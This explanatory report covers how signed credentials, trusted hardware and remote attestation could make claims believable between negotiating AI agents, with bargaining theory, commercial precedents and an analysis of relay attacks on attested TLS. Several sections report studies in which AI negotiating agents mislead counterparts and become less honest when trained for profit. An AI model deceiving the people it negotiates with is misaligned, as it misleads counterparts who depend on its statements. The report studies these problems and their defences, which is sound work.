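# Trusted hardware, signed credentials and attestation as proof of claims between negotiating AI agents

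## What would a negotiating agent want to prove, and why is its word not enough?

When two parties bargain, each knows things the other would like to know, such as how much it could pay, who else is bidding and what its representative may sign. Each also has a reason to distort what it says about them. Trusted hardware, signed credentials and attestation can turn some of these statements into evidence that the other party can check. A signed credential is a statement about someone that a third party, such as a bank, has digitally signed. Trusted hardware is a part of a processor built to keep out even the people who run the machine, and attestation lets a remote party check what program runs inside it.

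The question now matters in practice because software has begun to bargain for people. An AI negotiating agent is a language model with authority to make and accept offers for a person or firm, its principal. The counterpart is the other party together with its own agent. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran Project Deal, an experiment in which its Claude models bargained for about seventy people for a week. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and that the people then met and handed over the goods. In a small example from the same paper, a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if it had to. Its agent needs the second figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it would know how high it could push the price. So a principal wants its agent to be believed on some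 points while keeping others secret.

### The milling machine

A seller would sell a used milling machine for $60,000 if this buyer were its only customer. The buyer runs a workshop, and the machine is worth $100,000 to it. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $40,000 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. The buyer has $140,000 in one bank account and has authorised its agent to pay up to $90,000. The seller says it has an offer of $85,000 from someone else.

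Leaving that other offer aside, an even split of the surplus gives a price of $80,000. This price *p* also maximizes the product of the two gains, (*p* − 60,000) × (100,000 − *p*), which is the solution John Nash proposed for bargaining between equals. If *s* is the seller's reservation price and *b* the buyer's, then *p* = (*s* + *b*)/2, so every dollar by which a party misstates its reservation price moves the price by fifty cents if the other party believes it.

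The table shows what an agent would earn from some false statements if the listener believed them and the two sides then split the apparent surplus evenly. The gain is the difference from $80,000.

| False statement | Price if believed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer: "The machine is worth only $70,000 to us." | $65,000 | $15,000 |
| Buyer: "We have only $70,000." | $65,000 | $15,000 |
| Buyer's agent: "I may not go above $75,000." | $67,500 | $12,500 |
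| Seller: "We need at least $80,000." | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Seller: "We have another offer of $85,000," when it has none | $92,500, or $90,000 at the agent's present limit | $12,500, or $10,000 |

A threat can earn more than any of these. If the buyer convinced the seller that it would leave at any price above $61,000, the seller would do better to accept that price and gain $1,000 than to gain nothing, and the buyer would pay $19,000 less than in an even split. A true statement can also mislead. The agent's limit is $90,000, but the firm values the machine at $100,000 and could raise the limit with one message. A seller that mistook the limit for the buyer's reservation price would settle at $75,000.

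If both sides lie, the buyer claiming it can pay at most $70,000 and the seller claiming it can accept no less than $80,000, no price satisfies both claims and they lose the $40,000 of surplus. Better bargaining rules cannot always prevent this. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no procedure that the parties are willing to join and that gives them no reason to lie can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade (summarised in *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026).

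### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to show why such a statement can fail to convince even when it is true. A firm wants to put Sally in a demanding job if she is able and in an easy one if she is not. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the firm whether she is able, and the firm believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will say she is able whether or not it is true, so the firm learns nothing. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the general condition that talk can inform only if speakers in different situations want different responses from the listener.

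Negotiators in different situations mostly want the same response to what they say about price. Suppose only one in five sellers who could claim an $85,000 offer really has one. The other four would also gain from making the claim, so all five make it, and the buyer still puts the chance that it is true at one in five. If the buyer stays at $80,000, it gets the machine four times in five and gains $20,000 each time, an average of $16,000. Matching the supposed offer would gain it $15,000 every time, so it stays at $80,000. The one honest seller then sells to the other bidder for $85,000, though this buyer could have paid $88,000 and left both of them better off. Because the honest seller loses when it can't prove its claim, as the buyer does, an honest negotiator may want proof more than a dishonest one does.

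Talk carries some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment, and the milling machine can illustrate it if the sale includes a fitter to set the machine up. The buyer knows how many days of work its shop needs, but to the seller any figure from zero to ten is equally likely. The seller wants to send the fitter for exactly the days needed, while the buyer always wants half a day more. The seller therefore can't believe an exact figure, because the buyer would add half a day to it. If the seller subtracted the half day, the buyer would add a whole day instead.

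Two vague words can still convey some information. Suppose the seller sends the fitter for two days when the buyer says "a short job" and for seven when it says "a long job". A buyer that needs four days would like four and a half, which is midway between two and seven, so it does not care which word it uses. Buyers that need less say "short" and buyers that need more say "long". Two and seven are the average needs of those two groups, so the seller has no reason to respond differently. If the buyer wanted two and a half extra days instead of half a day, the seller could not learn even this much. Crawford and Sobel proved, under standard assumptions, that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in. They also showed that the listener does better as the two sides' interests come closer.

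Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, applied the idea to bargaining, where talk can matter because a negotiator cares about getting a deal as well as about the price. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found this trade-off in millions of online negotiations: goods listed at round multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers in a hurry can use a round number to signal it, and patient sellers do not copy them because they would rather wait for a better price. This helps a seller who wants to look eager, but not one who wants to look as if it had a rival bid. The machine is also a poor case for talk for another reason. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove that when the seller posts the final prices and there is a single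 good, preliminary talk cannot help either side, whereas with several goods, several units or repeated dealings it can.

AI agents do mislead each other in negotiations, as the theory says. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors had five models haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice, 320 times per model. One of the five, GPT-5.2, rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4, with 2 for an agent that withholds information without lying. When one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own, the informed agent scored between 1.01 and 1.26, which mostly means that its statements were misleading but technically true. In a simulated supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers that wanted large quantities pretended to want little at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, while buyers that wanted little pretended to want large quantities at a rate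 of 1.3%.

Despite the shading, the uninformed side took the larger share of the surplus with all five models in the haggling experiment, and an uninformed buyer played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the misrepresentations were "not credible enough to drive the price". The gains in the table above are therefore what an agent would get if its lie were believed, and these agents seldom got them.

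In the same experiment, agents became less honest when they were trained to make a profit. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for profit but not for deception as such. As a buyer, it shifted the price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $18,000 on the milling machine, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller instead cut honesty by up to 0.72, and in one version the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to it. These were one-off deals over groceries, and a language model judged honesty, so the exact figures may not carry over to machine tools. Still, a firm has little reason to take the word of an unknown agent trained for profit.

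### Hard evidence, and how a digital signature supplies it

Hard evidence, the opposite of cheap talk, is a statement that a party can make convincingly only if it is true. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk, where the speaker can lie at will, from verifiable information, where the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Sobel gives the example of a pianist. Given a piano, she can show that she plays at least as well as she just played, but not that she plays no better, because the listener may suspect that she held back. Formally, a speaker whose true situation is *t* can prove only statements of the form "my situation lies in the set *C*", where *C* contains *t*. The buyer with $140,000 might prove that it has at least $90,000, but it can never prove that it has at least $150,000.

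Four notions from cryptography and record-keeping do most of the work in giving an agent such statements.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The seller could send the hash of its rival offer today and the letter itself next week, and the buyer could check that the letter had not changed. But a hash does not hide content that someone can guess. If only the price in the letter were unknown, the buyer's computer could try every whole-dollar figure up to $200,000 in moments. Programs that use a hash to hide something therefore add a long random number to it before hashing it.

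A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash of a document. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show whether the text is true, whose key was used or when the text was signed. Because a copied signature passes the same check as the original, a checker who wants a fresh statement sends a random number and asks the signer to include it in the signed text.

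If the buyer signed the sentence "We hold $140,000", the signature would show who made the claim but not whether it was true. A signature is better evidence when it comes from someone who knows the balance and has no stake in the price of the machine. That party is called the issuer, and the statement it signs is a credential. Here the bank signs a statement that the holder of a certain public key had a balance of $140,000 at nine o'clock on a certain day. The buyer's agent presents this credential to the seller's agent, which checks the bank's signature and the date. The seller's agent then sends a random number for the buyer's agent to sign with the private key that matches the public key in the credential, so that a thief who has only a copy of the credential cannot use it. The seller now relies on the bank's records, the bank's care with its own private key, and the list that identifies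 the bank's public key, rather than on the buyer's honesty about the balance.

This plain credential shows the seller the buyer's full $140,000 balance, more than the buyer wants to reveal. A range proof, a kind of zero-knowledge proof, lets the buyer establish only that the balance is at least $90,000. There is some evidence that this difference affects bargaining between AI agents. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of identical models bargain over a single good, scoring an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. Grok 4.7 agents averaged 0.71 when they knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, but 0.17 when they saw both sides' exact limits. GPT-6 Sol agents instead improved from 0.71 to 0.83 when they saw the exact limits. A principal that does not know which model the other side uses therefore has reason to prove no more than it must.

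For some facts, no bank or registry could issue a credential. For example, nobody outside the buyer's firm knows what program its agent runs. In that case, an enclave (a program running in the isolated part of a processor) can supply a signed report about itself.

### What a proof has to settle

Sobel also gives the example of a doctor's framed diploma, which is very likely genuine and shows where and when she studied, but does not prove that she is a good doctor. Evidence in a negotiation can fall short in the same way, so it helps to ask separately whether it is genuine, whether it establishes the statement made, and whether that statement matters for the deal. The table applies these questions to the six claims an agent is most likely to want to prove.

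| Claim | Is the evidence genuine? | Does it establish the statement? | Does the statement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds of at least $90,000 | Did the bank sign, and how recently? | Is the money the buyer's own, or a loan for the day? | Will the money still be there when payment falls due? |
| Funds of at most $70,000 | Did the bank sign? | Does the buyer have other accounts, or credit? | Is money what limits the buyer's price? |
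| An outside offer of $85,000 | Did the other bidder sign? | Is that bidder independent of the seller, and bound by its offer? | Would the seller really take it? |
| Authority to pay up to $90,000 | Did the principal sign the mandate? | Is the mandate still in force? | How easily could the principal raise the limit? |
| A commitment to walk away above a stated price | Is the committed program the one that runs? | Can the principal cancel it or send a second agent? | Does the counterpart learn of it before making its own move? |
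| An honesty policy | Is the stated policy the one in use? | Does the policy stop misleading statements as well as false ones? | Did the principal give the agent true facts? |

The answers can differ for a single claim. Suppose the buyer presents its bank credential to support the statement "We have no more than $140,000." The credential is genuine, but it does not establish the statement, because the buyer may keep money at another bank. Even if the seller somehow knew the statement was true, it would have no reason to change its price, because the buyer would pay no more than $100,000 anyway.

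## How did commerce make such claims believable before computers?

Sellers wanted to know whether a buyer could pay long before banks could sign digital credentials. They relied on letters from banks, money left with a third party, and banks' promises to pay in the buyer's place. All three are still in use, and courts and regulators have had to decide who bears the loss when one fails.

### Proof of funds

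A proof-of-funds letter is a bank's signed and dated statement that a named customer has a certain sum. To support its bid for the milling machine, the workshop would ask its bank for one. The bank would look up the account and write that the workshop holds more than $90,000, and the workshop would pass the letter to the seller. A careful seller would then telephone the bank to confirm it, because a letterhead is easy to copy.

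The call helps only if the seller reaches the right person. The US Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Sentenced to 30 Months in Federal Prison for Wire Fraud* describes how a man named Clements forged proof-of-funds statements for a partner to show lenders. When a California company telephoned to check the accounts in May 2011, Clements posed as the man whose signature he had forged and confirmed the balances. A digital signature makes this trick harder because the checker doesn't have to recognise a voice.

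Even a genuine bank letter can mislead, because the money may leave the account an hour after the bank writes, or may never have been the customer's. The US Department of Justice's *Self-Described New York Money Manager Pleads Guilty* describes how the fraudster Thomas Bannon falsely told an entrepreneur that wealthy investors would, for a fee, "lease" funds and set up accounts in clients' names. If such a lease had been real, a bank could have truthfully confirmed a balance that would go back to its owner the next week.

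The bank may also be careless. The UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018) began with a gambler who wanted to cash cheques for up to £800,000 at a London casino. The casino's policy was to ask for a bank reference for twice the amount, and it had an associated company make the request to keep the purpose private. The bank gave a good reference for the gambler, whose account had never held any money, and the casino was left with two counterfeit cheques worth £1.25 million. The casino could not recover the loss from the bank because, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2018), the bank owed no duty of care to a principal it did not know about. An agent that collects references without naming its principal could likewise leave that principal unable to recover a loss from whoever gave the reference.

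### The adviser who answers for the cash

British takeover rules address several of these weaknesses by making a professional responsible for confirming that the bidder has the money. A company making a full cash bid offers to buy every share in another company, and shareholders need to know that the bidder will still have the cash weeks later. The Takeover Panel (2023), which supervises such bids, requires the bidder's financial adviser or another suitable third party to confirm that the bidder can pay if every shareholder accepts (Takeover Code, Rule 2.7(d)). For a bid of £2 a share for 100 million shares, the adviser must satisfy itself that the bidder can pay £200 million.

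Unlike a bank letter, this confirmation is about the future. Under Rule 2.7(a), a bidder should announce a firm offer only when it has every reason to believe that it can carry the offer through. Once it has announced the offer, it must normally go ahead. Suppose it plans to raise the £200 million by selling new shares, with underwriters who promise to buy any left over. Under the Takeover Panel's *Practice Statement 10*, it may not make the offer conditional on the underwriters remaining committed. The bidder and whoever confirms the cash must take all reasonable steps beforehand to satisfy themselves that the share sale will succeed.

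According to CMS Law-Now's *Clarification of Takeover Panel's approach to three Code rules* (2002), an adviser may have to produce the cash itself if the money fails to appear, unless it acted responsibly and took all reasonable steps. Suppose the adviser earns £1 million for its work on the £200 million bid. If it skipped its checks and would have to cover the whole sum, a one-in-200 chance that the money is missing would create an expected loss equal to its fee.

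The Panel can also punish offenders through private or public censure, reports to other regulators, and "cold-shouldering", under which regulated firms refuse to act for the offender (Takeover Panel, 2024). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cold shoulder ruling for breaches of the Takeover Code* (2019) describes a four-year cold shoulder for a Mr King, who had acquired more than 30% of the votes in Rangers football club. A missing cash confirmation was one of his breaches, but he had also failed to make a compulsory bid and misled the Panel. Hong Kong has a parallel rule, and under the SFC's *Practice Note 15* the regulator may demand the evidence behind a confirmation.

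The confirmation covers only the price already on offer, so the target company does not learn whether the bidder could have paid £250 million. A digital range proof limits disclosure in the same way.

### Escrow

A cash confirmation leaves the bidder in control of the money, while in escrow the buyer hands it to a neutral holder before the seller performs. If the parties settled on $80,000 for the milling machine, they would sign instructions that name the holder, the event that releases the money to the seller, and a deadline after which it goes back to the buyer. The buyer then transfers the money, the holder tells the seller that it has arrived, the seller delivers the machine, and the holder pays the seller when the agreed event happens.

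Once the buyer has put $80,000 in escrow, the seller no longer has to ask whether the buyer borrowed the money or will still have it on Friday, because the buyer cannot take it back before the deadline. The buyer loses the use of the money until then. Escrow also works better for carrying out a bargain than for reaching one. If the buyer deposited $90,000 before agreeing on a price, the seller would probably treat that amount as the opening bid.

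Much then depends on what triggers payment. If the holder pays only when the buyer approves the machine, a buyer that already has it in the workshop can withhold approval and demand a discount. The seller might accept $75,000 rather than fight over a machine 500 miles away. If the holder pays when the seller produces a shipping receipt, the seller can ship scrap and still get paid.

Both sides also depend on the holder. Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Williams v Central Bank of Nigeria* (2014) summarises a dispute over $6,520,190 that a man paid to an English solicitor in connection with a transaction dating from 1986. The solicitor was to hold the money until certain funds became available in Nigeria, but he took $500,000 for himself and paid the rest into the Central Bank of Nigeria's London account, in breach of trust. The holder may also be part of the fraud from the start. According to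 the US Department of Justice's *Self-Described Investment Fund Manager Sentenced to 57 Months' Imprisonment*, Bannon's scheme used a "purported attorney escrow account" to take $5 million.

### The letter of credit

A letter of credit avoids tying up the buyer's cash by putting a bank's promise in its place, and it makes documents the release event. The standard rules are the ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. The ICC is the International Chamber of Commerce, and its rules apply when a letter of credit expressly adopts them. If the milling machine had to cross an ocean, an $80,000 sale would go like this:

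1. The buyer, called the applicant, asks its bank for a letter of credit. The bank decides whether it trusts the buyer to repay it.
2. The bank issues a credit for $80,000 in favour of the seller, called the beneficiary. The credit lists the documents the seller must present, here an invoice and a bill of lading, and gives an expiry date. From then on, nobody can cancel or change it without the seller's agreement.
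3. A bank in the seller's country checks that the credit appears authentic and passes it on. If the seller doubts the foreign bank, a confirming bank can add its own promise to pay.
4. The seller hands the crated machine to a shipping line and receives the bill of lading, a receipt that its holder can later exchange for the cargo.
5. The seller presents its documents within 21 days of shipment and before the credit expires. The bank has five banking days to examine them.
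6. If the documents comply, the bank pays. The buyer repays its bank, receives the bill of lading and collects the machine.

The bank's promise is independent of the sale. If the buyer complains about a worn spindle, or goes bankrupt while the ship is at sea, the bank still owes the seller $80,000. The seller therefore needs to judge only whether the bank is sound and whether the credit is real. The check in step 3 matters because criminals forge letters of credit too. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Fraud Scheme Involving Fake Letters of Credit* is about a man who sold fake ones to victims around the United States.

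In step 5, the bank decides from the documents alone whether they "appear on their face" to comply. Banks can apply this test very literally. In *J. H. Rayner & Co., Ltd. v. Hambros Bank, Ltd* (1942, Lloyd's Law Reports), a bank refused documents for a cargo of groundnuts because they did not follow the exact wording of the credit, and the Court of Appeal sided with the bank. UCP 600 is somewhat looser, since details in different documents need not be identical but must not conflict. It also requires a bank that refuses documents to list every discrepancy in a single notice by the end of the fifth banking day, or lose the right to object.

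### When the crate holds rubbish

Now suppose the seller fills the crate with scrap iron of the right weight and nails it shut. Without opening it, the shipping line notes on the bill of lading that the crate is "said by shipper to contain" a milling machine. UCP 600 allows banks to accept that wording. The documents comply, so the bank pays $80,000 and the buyer must repay the bank. Under Article 34 of these ICC rules, banks are not liable if the documents are forged or the goods don't exist. The buyer can sue the seller if it can find the seller.

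The New York Supreme Court's *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941) created the best-known exception. Sztejn and a partner had agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow, India, and the Schroder bank issued a letter of credit. Transea shipped fifty crates and obtained documents describing the contents as bristles, but Sztejn alleged that the crates held cow hair and rubbish. He asked the court to stop Schroder from paying. The Chartered Bank, which had presented the documents for Transea, replied that the documents were in order and that nothing else concerned it.

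Justice Shientag let the case go ahead. He agreed that banks should not have to look behind the documents in a quarrel about quality, because sellers would then lose the prompt payment that letters of credit exist to provide. But he would not extend that protection to a seller who had deliberately shipped no bristles at all. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that Sztejn's account was true. Applied to the milling machine, his reasoning gives these results:

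| Situation | What happens to the $80,000 |
|---|---|
| The machine has a worn spindle | The bank pays, and the buyer pursues the seller |
| The crate holds scrap, and the bank learns of the fraud before the seller or its collecting agent presents the documents | The bank may refuse to pay |
| The crate holds scrap, but the bank paid before it had any warning | The bank keeps its protection if it took reasonable care |
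| The crate holds scrap, but another bank has bought the seller's payment demand in good faith | The issuing bank must pay that other bank |

The lawyer E. P. Ellinger (1962) opposed the exception in a case note, arguing that bankers should ignore any fraud that goes beyond the terms of the letter of credit. A buyer who regrets a purchase has a motive to allege fraud, and if the accusation alone could hold up payment, the seller would again depend on the buyer's good faith. Shientag's version of the exception reduces that danger by requiring deliberate fraud and early notice. But these requirements also make it weak protection for buyers, who will often see the goods only after the bank has paid.

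A buyer does better to require, at the start, a certificate from an engineer who has tested the machine and watched the crate being closed. Writing into the credit that the machine must work isn't enough, because under Article 14(h) banks disregard a condition unless the credit names a document to show it has been met. The credit should name the engineer, since if it asks only for an "independent" one, anyone but the seller may sign. The bank still checks the certificate and not the machine, so a bribed engineer defeats the requirement. The same problem arises when an honest AI agent's principal feeds it false facts.

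### Minimums, and who pays for a mistake

All of these devices can support the claim that a buyer has at least a certain amount, but not that it has no more. For example, a letter of credit for $80,000 does not show that the buyer would have refused to pay $95,000.

The Takeover Code lets a bidder set a ceiling on its price without proving that it can't pay more. Under Rule 2.5, a potential bidder that calls its price "final" may not later offer more, unless it reserved the right to do so or the circumstances are wholly exceptional. Its statement is believable because the Panel can stop it from bidding higher, even if it has plenty of money left.

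These methods differ most in what the trusted party stands to lose. The bank in the Playboy case owed the casino nothing for a worthless reference, whereas a careless takeover adviser may have to pay £200 million, and a bank that issues a letter of credit owes the money itself. A digital signature on a bank's statement would not change this, because the seller would still need a contract or a rule of law to make the bank pay if the statement were wrong.

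## How does remote attestation work, and what does it state?

Suppose the workshop that wants the milling machine tells the seller that its agent runs a certain published program. No bank or registry can certify that claim, and neither can ordinary web security. When two agents connect over TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure connections, a certificate ties an encryption key to a domain name. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that the certificate does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use.

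The seller can use remote attestation to check the workshop's code. The workshop's processor signs a report on the program it has loaded, and the seller checks the signature against certificates from the processor's manufacturer, usually AMD or Intel. The manufacturer's role is like that of the bank that certifies a balance.

### Keeping the operator out

On an ordinary server, the operator can read and change anything in memory. The workshop could show the seller a trustworthy program and then alter it. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating a program from the operating system and the machine's operator. The typical user is a company that rents servers and doesn't want the cloud provider to see its data. In a negotiation, the operator may be the workshop itself, so the protection has to work against the party making the claim.

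AMD's design, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. A cloud server runs many of these under a control program called the hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the design is meant to protect the virtual machine even from a hostile hypervisor. A small separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller by a route the hypervisor cannot reach. The controller encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules, so the data is readable only inside the chip.

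Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy. Suppose the agent has noted in memory that its last offer was $80,000. Without reading the note, the hypervisor could put back an encrypted copy of the page that it saved an hour earlier, when the figure was $70,000. SEV-SNP therefore checks memory accesses against a table of which pages belong to which virtual machine, so that the program can detect the swap.

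The operator can still pause the virtual machine or switch it off, so a workshop that dislikes how the talks are going can stop them. It can also observe how long the program's operations take, which may reveal something about what the program is doing.

Intel's SGX isolates selected parts of an application in a process enclave, whereas Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire confidential virtual machine (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). With SGX, the workshop could protect only the small piece of code that holds its signing key and checks each offer against its limit, and the seller would have only that code to review. With a confidential virtual machine, the workshop could run its whole agent unchanged, but the seller would also have to trust the operating system inside, where a bug could let an attacker in.

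A language model normally runs on a graphics processor, whose memory lies outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor can extend the protected area to that memory. The graphics processor signs its own report on its hardware and firmware. That report does not identify the model, so a program in the confidential virtual machine must hash the model file before loading it. If the workshop's agent sends its questions to an outside provider's model, the workshop's report covers only the program that sends them.

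### One attestation, step by step

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body. An *attester* produces *evidence* about itself. A *verifier* checks the evidence against the expected values and the chip maker's certificates, and a *relying party* acts on the result. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes a complete exchange in Cocos AI, their platform for joint computation on private data. In the version below, the workshop's agent is the attester and runs on an AMD chip, while the seller's agent is both verifier and relying party.

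1. Before the talks, the workshop publishes its agent's program. The seller, or an auditor it trusts, computes the measurement that this program should have.
2. When the workshop starts the enclave, the chip's secure processor hashes the code and settings it loads. The resulting hash is the measurement.
3. The seller's agent sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Cocos AI uses one of 64 bytes.
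4. The workshop's agent creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave and hashes the public key together with the nonce.
5. It asks the secure processor for a report and supplies this hash for a field that programs may fill as they like. The secure processor signs the measurement, the firmware version, the chip's identifier and this field together, with a key derived from fuses that AMD set during manufacture.
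6. The seller's agent checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key, and makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of them.
7. It compares the measurement with the expected one, rejects outdated firmware, and recomputes the hash of the public key and the nonce.
8. If everything matches, the two agents complete an encrypted connection that uses this key.

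An old report fails at step 7, because it cannot contain a number that the seller's agent has only just chosen.

The seller's agent then attests to the workshop's agent in the same way. The workshop's agent sends its own nonce and compares the report with the program the seller published. The two sides may use different programs and makes of chip, as long as each knows which measurement to expect. In Cocos AI, only one side runs in an enclave and the other can identify itself with a registered key, so two bargaining agents would need to run the whole exchange in both directions.

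The workshop should keep its $90,000 limit out of the measured settings, because the seller's computer could work out the figure from the hash by trying guesses. The workshop can instead send the limit to the enclave over an encrypted connection after launch, and the seller learns nothing about it.

Publishing the program may reveal how the agent bargains. The passport model in RFC 9334 helps with this. The workshop sends its evidence to an independent verifier and shows the seller only the signed result, much as a traveller shows a passport. The seller does not see the program and relies on the verifier's judgement of it.

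### What the report leaves out

When every check succeeds, the seller knows that a genuine AMD chip with acceptable firmware loaded exactly this program, and that software in the enclave requested the report after the seller's agent sent its nonce. The checks do not establish several other things that matter to the seller.

| What the seller wants to know | What the report contains | What else the seller needs |
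|---|---|---|
| Is the program any good? | Its hash | A review of the source code, and a way to rebuild the program and get the same hash |
| Which model and instructions does the agent use? | Nothing, if the program loads them after launch | A program that hashes them and puts the result in the free field |
| Are the agent's facts true? | Nothing | Credentials from banks or other issuers |
| Who owns the machine? | The chip's identifier | A trustworthy list that matches identifiers to owners |
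| Where does the machine stand? | Nothing | Confirmation from the company that houses it |

If the workshop loaded a program with a hidden back door, the chip would measure and sign it just as correctly. As Asad and colleagues write, "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior." The gap between identity and behavior is wide for a language-model agent, because changing its instructions can make an honest negotiator deceptive without changing the program around it. Whether attestation can cover an agent's honesty policy therefore depends on what the measured program does with its instructions.

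Ownership and location matter because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop someone who opens the machine and attaches equipment to it. Asad and colleagues explain that the design does not rely on the cloud company to run the hypervisor honestly, but does rely on it not to attack the hardware physically. This is reasonable for a large cloud company that earns nothing from the price of a milling machine. But if the server is in the workshop's back room, the design relies on the good behaviour of the party that the seller is trying to check. Researchers have broken such hardware with physical access, and the attestation report would look the same wherever the server was.

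### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Anyone who has a signed report can pass it on. Suppose the workshop runs the published agent in an enclave but bargains through a doctored agent on another computer. If the doctored agent could pass the seller's nonce to the enclave and return the report, the seller would see a fresh nonce, a genuine chip and the right measurement while talking to a different program. This is a relay attack, which *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) defines as using evidence from a valid device to attest a compromised one. The paper treats resistance to it as critical for any attestation protocol.

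The public key in step 4 guards against this. While the connection opens, the agent at the other end has to show that it holds the matching private key, which the doctored agent doesn't have. The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays inside the enclave.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, showed why that condition matters. They studied designs that send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on their encryption keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found that all of these designs can let a client accept evidence from one genuine machine while talking to another. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

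If a design ties the report to a nonce and a public key, an attacker must first obtain the matching private key. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, all use this design. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for Cocos AI in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists physical access to the server and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, among the possible ways to get the key.

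Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, ties the attestation report only to a random number from the TLS handshake. The researchers who found the relay attack say an attacker can relay that number to a genuine enclave without stealing any key. Meta's inclusion among the affected systems rests on their own analysis. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack, but its review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

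The finders also mention a case that matters more for negotiation, in which someone outside the enclave has the private key from the start. If the workshop generated the key on its own computer and installed it in the enclave, it could give the doctored agent a copy without breaking into anything. The seller can rule this out by checking that the measured program creates its own key and never exports it, as in step 4.

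### Remedies, and the dispute over severity

TLS creates its keys in stages. The two computers first agree on a shared secret, then derive a key that protects the rest of the handshake, and then derive the key that encrypts their messages, such as an offer of $80,000. Ideally the attestation report would be tied to this last key. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, March 2026) reported that every design it examined failed to tie the report even to the shared secret.

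Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues revise this in a fuller account, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026). Designs that include a value computed from the client's opening message do reach the first stage, though a relay remains possible. The researchers' own proposed change to the handshake reaches the second. They think attestation within the handshake may never reach the third without further assumptions.

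They therefore recommend attesting after the handshake. The two agents first open an encrypted connection, and the program in the enclave then puts a value derived from that connection's keys into the report's free field. A doctored agent in the middle would have one connection to the seller and another to the enclave, with different keys, so the report would not match the seller's connection. However, messages can flow before the check is complete. This drawback is acceptable for negotiating agents if they withhold their offers and credentials until both reports have passed.

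Some developers have already changed course. The consortium archived its demonstration project in July 2026, and the protocol draft behind it was withdrawn a day later. In September the software company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI's developers first planned to adopt the finders' change to the handshake and to look into attestation after the handshake as a longer-term step. An IETF draft compares attestation before, during and after the handshake and collects the opinions of working-group members, who have not yet agreed on one approach.

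People also disagree about how serious the flaw is. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis but point out that an attacker would have to both break the enclave's isolation and intercept the connection, which they consider difficult on well-configured current hardware. Sardar and colleagues reply that attestation adds little if everything depends on one key staying secret, and they call attested TLS "currently one of the weakest links in the ecosystem".

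They support this with scores from CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs from 0 to 10. The flaw scored 7.5, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious TLS bug from 2014, while several recent attacks on the hardware itself scored 5.9 or less. These comparisons are weak evidence, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the new flaw as hard to exploit and as requiring local access. Two of the hardware attacks on the finders' list have no score at all, because the chip makers don't promise to prevent physical attacks.

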